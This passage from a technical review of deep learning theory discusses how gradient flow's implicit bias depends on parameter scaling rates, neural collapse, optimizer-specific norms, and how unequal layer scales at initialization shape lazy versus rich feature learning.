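The theorem also assumes conditional separability, which Kunin and colleagues call the strongest of the assumptions they add to earlier work. Under this assumption, the network can separate the training data only if its highest-rate parameters keep at least some minimum size after rescaling. ResNet-18 meets this condition because it cannot classify anything without its last layer. A two-layer network with biases meets it only if it cannot separate the data without its output bias, b₂. One spare hidden neuron can replace b₂, because its output is constant when its incoming weight is zero and its bias is positive. So the theorem does not apply to most wide networks of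 this type.

### An easier task with a smaller margin

The asymmetric norm can make a classifier less robust. In an example by Kunin and colleagues, a linear classifier has to separate training data that fill two balls of radius r, centred at μ and −μ, where μ has length 1. The homogeneous model has one parameter for each coefficient of the classifier. The quasi-homogeneous model does this for only some coefficients and writes each of the others as a product of several parameters. The single-parameter coefficients have the highest rate, so gradient flow minimises only those.

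Let ρ be the length of the part of μ that lies along the other coordinates, those with product coefficients. On these coordinates alone the balls overlap if r is greater than ρ. The classifier then needs its highest-rate coefficients, and the theorem applies. The distance from the decision boundary to the balls is 1 − r for the homogeneous model and

√(1 − ρ²/r²) · (√(1 − ρ²) − √(r² − ρ²))

for the quasi-homogeneous one. With ρ = 0.5 and a radius of 0.6, these distances are 0.40 and about 0.30. Shrinking the balls to a radius of 0.51 makes the task easier, and the homogeneous model's distance rises to 0.49. The quasi-homogeneous model's distance falls to about 0.15.

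This happens because the product coefficients are not penalized, so the classifier relies on them as heavily as it can. At a radius of 0.51 they are almost enough to separate the balls, and the boundary tilts until it passes close to both. The harm depends on the data, and if ρ is zero, the two models do equally well.

### Discarding unnecessary parameters

The theorem does not cover the case where r is below ρ, when the classifier can work without its highest-rate coefficients. Kunin and colleagues simulated this case in three dimensions, with coefficients of rates 1, 0.2 and 0.1. The first coefficient collapsed as the radius fell to 0.5. As the radius fell further, the distance to the balls recovered, then collapsed again at 0.25, where the classifier could also work without the second coefficient.

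From this they conjectured a cascading minimisation, in which gradient flow drives all parameters above some rate to zero, relative to their expected growth, and minimises the norm of the parameters at that rate. Nacson and colleagues had already suggested something similar for ensembles, which add up the outputs of several networks. They proved that minimising the loss under an increasingly loose limit on the norm discards the shallowest network if the ensemble can fit the data without it, and conjectured that the next shallowest would be discarded next. For gradient flow, the direct evidence in the 2022 study comes from a single linear task. The general conjecture remains unproved because it is hard to show that the margin still grows in the required way when the highest-rate parameters are zero.

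A later theorem does imply the first step of the cascade for some networks. Cai, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent for Non-Homogeneous Deep Networks*, studied nearly homogeneous networks, whose departures from homogeneity grow more slowly than the output. In the two-layer network, b₂ is such a departure. The theorem requires the loss to be small relative to the size of the weights, and here an average loss below e^(−‖θ‖)/n is enough. Every score is then greater than ‖θ‖. Since b₂ cannot be larger than ‖θ‖, the rest of the network must already classify every example correctly. From then on, the scores grow like log t, where t is the training time, but ‖θ‖ grows only like √(log t). The share of the output that comes from b₂ therefore shrinks to zero, as the conjecture predicts. The 2022 theorem covers the case where the network needs b₂.

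Cai and colleagues criticise both earlier studies for leaving out many common activation functions. Their theorem covers several of these, such as GELU, but excludes normalization layers and the softmax attention used in Transformers, so it cannot replace the 2022 theorem for a standard ResNet-18.

### Neural collapse

Normalization layers matter for neural collapse, a pattern that Papyan, Han and Donoho reported in 2020. In deep classifiers that kept training after fitting their data, the features (the outputs of the last hidden layer) of all training examples in a class converged to a single point. The class points formed the corners of a regular simplex centred at the origin, which is an equilateral triangle for three classes and a regular tetrahedron for four. Each class's weight vector in the last layer pointed towards its own corner, and the network assigned new inputs to the class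 with the nearest corner. Neural collapse concerns the features of examples, unlike stochastic collapse, in which neurons vanish or become identical.

Kunin and colleagues derive the pattern from the asymmetric norm. If normalization fixes the length of every feature vector at 1, the last layer has rate 1 and the earlier layers have rate 0. The theorem's problem is then to minimise the sum of the squared weights and biases of the last layer while the correct class outscores every other class by at least 1. The earlier layers' weights are not included in that sum, so a sufficiently expressive network can put the features wherever they allow the smallest last-layer weights.

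With two classes, a feature vector of length 1 can make the first class outscore the second by at most the distance between their weight vectors. It reaches this maximum when it points from the second weight vector towards the first. The weight vectors must therefore be at least 1 apart, and the shortest such pair point in opposite directions with length ½ each. All features of each class then sit at a single point, opposite that of the other class. With more classes, each weight vector must be at least 1 away from the convex hull of the others, the smallest convex shape that contains them. The smallest weight vectors that meet this condition form a regular simplex.

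Many earlier explanations treated the features as variables that training could move directly, often with an added penalty on their size. The 2022 analysis by Kunin and colleagues does not require this penalty and follows all the network's parameters. Its proof covers any number of classes, as long as the last hidden layer has at least as many neurons as classes. However, the proof covers only global optima, while gradient flow is guaranteed to reach only a KKT point. Kunin and colleagues acknowledge that training may end at a saddle or local minimum without neural collapse, so their description of the mechanism as "universal" goes beyond the proof. The proof also makes the strong assumption that the earlier layers can give the training examples any set of normalised features.

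### Slow convergence and finite steps

All these theorems describe the limit of endless training, and convergence is very slow. For the linear classifier, Soudry and colleagues showed that after t steps the loss falls like 1/t, but the gap to the maximum margin shrinks only like 1/log t. Halving the gap therefore requires squaring the number of steps, say from a thousand to a million. They suggest that this slow improvement helps explain why further training can be useful even when the training loss is already tiny. Lyu and Li also saw slow margin growth in an image network trained on MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits. After 10,000 epochs at a fixed learning rate, the normalised margin was about 0.00018. It reached about 0.0012 when they raised the learning rate as the loss fell.

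Smorodinsky, Gimpelson and Safran (2026) proved in *On the Rate of Convergence of GD in Non-linear Neural Networks* that even a tiny nonlinear network can be this slow. Their network has two ReLU neurons and two training examples, at −1 and 1, so the best boundary is at 0. If the biases start at zero, the boundary starts there too, but unequal starting weights make gradient descent move it away and then bring it back at a rate of 1/ln t. In about a tenth of the runs that fit the data, getting within 0.01 of the best margin would take more than 10⁴⁰ steps.

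This weakens the case for the asymmetric norm as an explanation of ordinary trained networks. Kunin and colleagues note that such biases may become visible only when the loss is impractically low. They also warn that finite steps could change the theorem, because gradient descent steadily increases the length of the weights before a normalization layer, while gradient flow keeps it constant. Cai and colleagues allow finite steps of any size, provided that the loss is already low enough for that size, but they do not cover networks with normalization layers.

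### Adam and Muon minimise other norms

The choice of optimizer also determines which norm stays small. Gronich and Vardi (2026), in *The Implicit Bias of Adam and Muon on Smooth Homogeneous Neural Networks*, found that Adam leads to KKT points of a problem that minimises the largest absolute value of any weight. Raising one weight from 3 to 4 doesn't change this maximum if another weight is already 4, but it does increase the ordinary Euclidean norm. Muon, a newer optimizer that updates whole weight matrices, minimises the largest spectral norm, the greatest factor by which any of the matrices can stretch a vector.

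The proofs use the limit of infinitely small steps with a decaying learning rate, and assume that the direction of the weights converges. They also leave out the small constant that Adam normally adds to avoid division by zero, because in the limit it would dominate and make Adam behave like gradient descent. In experiments on 2,048 MNIST digits, gradient descent, Adam and Muon each did well on the margin the theory assigns to it. Signum, a simpler optimizer that uses only the sign of each averaged gradient, achieved a larger margin than Adam in the norm the theory assigns to Adam.

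Gronich and Vardi leave non-homogeneous networks as an open problem for these optimizers, so it is unknown whether Adam also singles out the highest-rate parameters in a network with biases or normalization layers.

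## How unequal layer scales at the start speed up feature learning

The 2024 study by Kunin and colleagues also uses gradient flow, but it concerns early training, when a network either forms new internal features or relies on the ones it started with. The relative size of the starting weights in different layers helps determine which happens and how quickly.

### Lazy and rich learning

In lazy learning, a network fits its data while its internal features stay almost as they were at the start. In rich learning, it fits the data by changing them. Researchers usually tell the two apart with the neural tangent kernel (NTK), a matrix that says how a training step on one example changes the output on another. For inputs x and x′, its entry is

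K(x, x′) = Σ ηₚ · ∂f(x)/∂θₚ · ∂f(x′)/∂θₚ,

where the sum runs over all the weights θₚ, each with its learning rate ηₚ. If K stays fixed, the network learns as a linear model with a fixed set of features would. Kunin and colleagues measure its movement by the kernel distance, which is 1 minus the cosine similarity between the matrices at two times. The distance is 0 if K has changed only in overall size.

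Arthur Jacot and colleagues showed in 2018 that K stays fixed in a standard network of infinite width. Lénaïc Chizat, Edouard Oyallon and Francis Bach found in 2019 that a network of any size becomes lazy if its output starts at zero and is multiplied by a large enough constant, because tiny changes in the weights are then enough to fit the data. Simon, Kunin and colleagues reproduced the effect in *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (2026) with a student network of 200 ReLU neurons trained to imitate a teacher with three. With an output multiplier of 0.1, the student's weights grew and clustered around the teacher's directions. With a multiplier of 30, the loss still fell, but the weights hardly moved.

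These results led to the view that a small overall scale at the start makes learning rich. Shahar Azulay and colleagues added in 2021 that the layers' relative scale matters too. In their two-layer linear networks, learning was rich when the layers started at equal scales and tended to be lazy when they did not. The 2024 study shows that the effect also depends on which layer starts at the larger scale.

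### One neuron and three starting points

The smallest model in the study has a single linear neuron, f(x) = a w·x, with a vector w of incoming weights and one outgoing weight a. It computes the same functions as linear regression with coefficients β = aw. Let g be the gradient of the squared error with respect to β. Gradient flow, with a separate learning rate for each layer, gives

da/dt = −η_a w·g, dw/dt = −η_w a g.

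Now consider the quantity

δ = η_w a² − η_a‖w‖².

Both of its terms change at the same rate, −2η_aη_w a(w·g), so δ keeps its starting value throughout training. This conserved quantity comes from the rescaling symmetry between the layers, as in the 2013 linear network. The product β moves according to

dβ/dt = −(η_w a² I + η_a wwᵀ) g,

where I is the identity matrix. The matrix in brackets determines how strongly β responds to the gradient in each direction. Along w, the response is η_w a² + η_a‖w‖², and across w it is only η_w a². The NTK is the same matrix with x on one side and x′ on the other, so learning is lazy when this matrix stays fixed.

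Take three starts in which β has length 0.01 and both learning rates are 1. Suppose that the inputs are two-dimensional and whitened, that the correct β has length 0.1, and that w starts at 60° to it. The equations then give these values:

| Start | a | ‖w‖ | δ | Response across w | Response along w | Time to turn within 8° of the target | Final kernel distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
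| Upstream | 1 | 0.01 | 0.9999 | 1 | 1.0001 | 0.4 | below 0.001 |
| Balanced | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0 | 0.01 | 0.02 | 21 | 0.15 |
| Downstream | 0.01 | 1 | −0.9999 | 0.0001 | 1.0001 | 250 | 0.74 |

From the upstream start, a rises only to about 1.005, while w grows tenfold. The matrix stays close to the identity, and β follows the path of ordinary linear regression. Learning is lazy as measured by the NTK, even though w turns towards the target. Learning is lazy here only because δ is large compared with the target. If the correct β had length 1, a² would rise from 1 to 1.6, and the NTK would change noticeably.

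With the balanced start, both layers grow from 0.1 to about 0.32. The matrix becomes ten times larger and its favoured direction turns as w turns, so learning is rich from the beginning.

The downstream start makes it 10,000 times easier for β to change its length than its direction. Within a few units of time, β reaches the best fit available along its starting direction, and the NTK barely changes. β turns only after that, and very slowly. Kunin and colleagues call this a delayed rich regime, and it ends with the largest kernel change of the three.

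### Which solution each start selects

If there are fewer training examples than input dimensions, many values of β fit the data perfectly. Kunin and colleagues proved that gradient flow selects the one that minimises

⅓(s − 2δ)√(s + δ) − √2‖w₀‖ (β̂₀·β), with s = √(δ² + 4‖β‖²),

provided that β never passes through zero. Here w₀ is the starting w, β̂₀ is the starting direction of β, and both learning rates are 1. The first term favours a short β and the second favours the starting direction. Azulay and colleagues had proved an equivalent result for δ ≥ 0, and the 2024 study extends it to downstream starts.

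This bias arises because every update to w is a combination of training inputs, so the part of w perpendicular to all of them never changes. Suppose there is one training example in two dimensions, the shortest β that fits it has length 0.1, and w again starts at 60° to that solution. Gradient flow then selects a β that is 5° from the shortest solution after the upstream start, 16° after the balanced start and 58° after the downstream start. As the starting product shrinks, upstream and balanced starts both lead to the shortest solution, but after a strongly downstream start β keeps nearly its original direction.

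In linear networks with many neurons, each neuron has its own δ. If the hidden layer is at least as wide as both the input and the output, learning is lazy when the δs are all large and positive or all large and negative. It becomes rich as they all approach zero. For a special set of starting weights, Kunin and colleagues derived the bias on the network's singular values, the strengths of the patterns it has learned. The rich limit penalises their sum, which favours a few strong patterns, whereas the lazy limit penalises the sum of their squares.

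### Why the result reverses in ReLU networks

In a linear network, every neuron responds to every input. A ReLU neuron responds only to inputs on one side of a boundary, and the direction of w sets that boundary. For strongly upstream neurons, the NTK is roughly

K(x, x′) ≈ x·x′ Σ aₖ²,

where the sum includes only the neurons active on both inputs. Even if every aₖ stays fixed, K changes when neurons turn and become active on different inputs.

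Upstream neurons turn very fast. The gradient pushes w with a strength proportional to a, and the same push turns a short vector further than a long one, so a neuron turns at a speed proportional to a/‖w‖. This ratio is 100 for the upstream start, 1 for the balanced one and 0.01 for the downstream one. The upstream network can therefore change its features almost completely while its weights move only a little. A wide downstream network can usually fit the data by changing the strength of its neurons without turning them. If it has too few neurons for that, it enters the delayed rich phase.

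Kunin and colleagues tested this with a teacher network of three neurons and student networks of 50 ReLU neurons, using 20 training examples in two dimensions. Each student neuron's weights started at the sizes in the table above. The upstream student aligned closely with the teacher's directions, and the downstream student did not align at all. They then used 1,000 examples in 100 dimensions, with 16 random seeds for each combination of overall and relative scale. The test loss was lowest for upstream starts with a small overall scale. Their main text and the two-dimensional plots show that this region is rich, although they call it lazy in one figure caption.

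The result agrees with earlier work on infinitely wide networks. Tao Luo and colleagues mapped the regimes of two-layer ReLU networks by overall scale and by the ratio of the layers' scales. Training is lazy at large overall scale, and also at small scales if the first layer starts much larger than the second. Outside this lazy region, the neurons condense onto a few directions. *Learning reshapes power-law anisotropy in internal representations* (2026) likewise associates feature learning with a second layer that starts larger than the first. Yizhou Xu and Liu Ziyin found another exact solution for the transition between lazy and rich learning in a finite network, but only for a linear model with one-dimensional data, so it leaves out the turning towards a target that distinguishes upstream from downstream starts.

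### Which neuron learns the feature

With standard random weights, δ averages zero but differs from neuron to neuron, so a network contains some upstream and some downstream neurons. Kunin and colleagues left the effect of this mixture to future work. Wang (2026) studied this effect for a teacher with a single neuron in *Hidden Gauge Controls Feature Specialization in ReLU Networks*.

In Wang's example, eight student neurons start with the same direction and each contribute an eighth of the output. If their relative scales are also equal, they stay identical and share the teacher's feature. If one is upstream (δ = 32) and seven are downstream (δ = −32), the upstream neuron learns the whole feature and the contributions of the other seven vanish. The upstream neuron removes the error before the others have turned far, and they stop turning once it is gone. The two networks make the same predictions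 as each other at the start and end of training.

Wang proved this for Gaussian inputs, starting angles of up to 60° and a large enough imbalance. A single student neuron takes longer to align from a downstream start than from an upstream start, by a factor that grows as δ². The seven unused neurons resemble the vanishing neurons of stochastic collapse, but they lose their function without any gradient noise. Only their outgoing weights go to zero, while the length of their incoming weights approaches √32, about 5.7.

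### Experiments in deeper networks

Kunin and colleagues ran four experiments to test whether upstream starts also help in networks their theory does not cover. In each, they divided the starting weights of an early part of the network by a factor α. Where the network had no normalization layers, they also multiplied the last layer by α to keep the starting output unchanged. An α above 1 makes the start more upstream.

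The first experiment trained LeNet-5, a small image network, on MNIST for 500 epochs with batches of 512 and a learning rate of 0.0001, with results averaged over eight runs. The NTK's movement tracked changes in which neurons were active more closely than it tracked how far the weights moved. Changing α could strengthen or weaken the NTK's movement.

For the second, they trained a small ResNet on CIFAR-10 without weight decay and enlarged its filters, the patches of weights that slide over the image, from 3×3 to 15×15 pixels. Upstream starts produced smoother filters that looked more like edge detectors, which are easier to interpret. All the networks reached similar accuracy, so the clearer filters did not improve classification. A caption in the appendix attributes the smoother filters to "a small initialization (α < 1)". That phrase contradicts itself, because dividing the weights by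 a number below 1 makes them larger. The main text supports the small initialization.

The third experiment measured how many examples a network needs to learn a hierarchical task. The Random Hierarchy Model generates such tasks by using random rules to replace each class label with a pair of symbols, then each symbol with another pair, and so on. With eight classes, eight symbols per level, three levels and four alternative pairs for each label or symbol, it can generate 131,072 different inputs. Kunin and colleagues trained a network with three hidden layers of 64 neurons, using six values of α from 0.03 to 10 and six seeds. The network needed fewer examples with upstream starts and more with downstream starts.

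The last experiment was about grokking, in which a network memorises its training data and only much later suddenly starts to do well on new examples. Several researchers explain grokking as a late change from lazy to rich learning. If so, an upstream start should make it happen sooner. Kunin and colleagues trained a one-layer Transformer on modular arithmetic and divided only its token and position embeddings, less than 6% of its parameters, by α, from 0.1 to 10. They also varied the scale of the output from 0.5 to 1.5, and ran five seeds per setting for up to 30,000 steps. The network reached 99% accuracy on unseen examples soonest with an upstream start in the rich regime.

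The four experiments support the practical prediction better than they support the mechanism. Only the LeNet-5 experiment measured activation patterns directly. In a deep network, changing which neurons are active in one layer also alters the inputs to every later layer, and the two-layer equations do not include this effect.

### How long an imbalance lasts

Real training also breaks the conservation law. In *Neural Mechanics* (2020), Kunin, Ganguli and others had studied how this happens, and the 2024 study lists finite steps and gradient noise among its main omissions. For the single linear neuron with the same learning rate η in both layers, one step of gradient descent changes a² − ‖w‖² by

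η²((w·g)² − a²‖g‖²).

If a is larger than ‖w‖, this change is negative whenever the gradient is not zero, so each such step reduces an upstream neuron's imbalance between a and ‖w‖. Over a fixed stretch of training time, the total reduction is proportional to η, so it is small at small learning rates. Weight decay also shrinks the imbalance, as does label noise in the linear model of stochastic collapse. An upstream start may still have most of its effect before the imbalance fades, because upstream neurons change direction fastest at the beginning.

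*Minor First, Major Last* (2026) analyses sharpness-aware minimization, an optimizer that computes each gradient at a nearby point where the loss is higher. In a simple two-layer linear network, this method balanced unequal layers exponentially fast.

Separate learning rates can also create an imbalance, since δ contains them as well as the weights. Raising the first layer's learning rate makes a start more upstream without changing any weight. In *Balancing Learning Rates Across Layers*, Pang, Kothapalli and colleagues (2026) calculated the test loss of linear networks after one and two steps of gradient descent, holding the sum of two layers' learning rates fixed. Equal rates did not give the lowest test loss after one step, but they were locally optimal after two steps in sufficiently wide two-layer networks. Simulations with a width of 1,000 matched the formulas closely. The two-step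 result fits the 2024 finding that linear networks learn features fastest when their layers are balanced. It doesn't apply to the advantage of upstream starts in ReLU networks, which depends on neurons switching on and off.

### Features learned one at a time

*Alternating Gradient Flows* (Kunin, Marchetti and colleagues, 2025), a later study co-authored by Ganguli, follows two-layer networks beyond the first alignment. The networks start with very small weights of roughly equal size in both layers. Their loss then often falls in sudden drops separated by long plateaus, which the paper approximates by a cycle with two phases.

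At first, all neurons are dormant, meaning too small to affect the output. Each one turns towards the direction where its output correlates best with the remaining error. This correlation is its utility U. In many networks, a dormant neuron's size grows exponentially at rate 2U, so a neuron that starts at size r and is already aligned reaches size 1 after time log(1/r)/(2U). The first neuron to reach this size becomes active. The active neurons then adjust together until the loss stops falling. This leaves a new error for the dormant neurons to align with, and the cycle repeats. In a two-layer linear network, the highest utility is half the strength of the strongest remaining pattern, so the network learns stronger patterns first, as in the 2013 solution.

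The main new result concerns modular addition, which works like addition on a 12-hour clock, where 9 + 5 = 2. The network represents each number by shifting a fixed list of p values, called the template, by that many places. Its task is to output the template shifted by the sum. Any template is a sum of cosine waves of different frequencies. For neurons that square their input, the theory predicts that the network learns these frequencies one by one, from strongest to weakest.

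In a simulation with p = 20, the template had three frequencies with strengths of 10, 5 and 2.5. The predicted loss fell from 6.56 to 1.56, then to 0.31 and finally to zero, and gradient descent followed this prediction closely. The lower bound on the wait for each frequency is inversely proportional to the cube of its strength, so halving the strength multiplies the bound by eight if the dormant neurons are equally large.

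This result does not explain grokking, because the network trains on all p² pairs of numbers and has no unseen examples. It also does not determine the order in which the network learns frequencies under the usual encoding, in which a number is a list of zeros with a single one, because all frequencies then have the same strength. The derivation of the second phase assumes that a whole group of neurons becomes active at once. The only new proof that the cycle matches gradient flow covers diagonal linear networks, in which each neuron handles one input, and holds only as the starting weights approach zero. Kunin and colleagues note that real loss curves do not always show steps, and that their method applies only to two-layer networks.

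Simon and colleagues nevertheless cite solvable models as one of five lines of evidence that a scientific theory of deep learning is emerging. They compare them to the harmonic oscillator and the hydrogen atom, which physicists solve exactly to build intuition about more complicated systems. The most consistent lesson they draw from linear networks is that networks learn some components of a task before others, and that small starting weights, greater depth and stronger gradient noise reinforce this tendency. They are more cautious about models that are nonlinear in both the data and the weights, because each captures only part of how such networks learn and no framework yet unites them.
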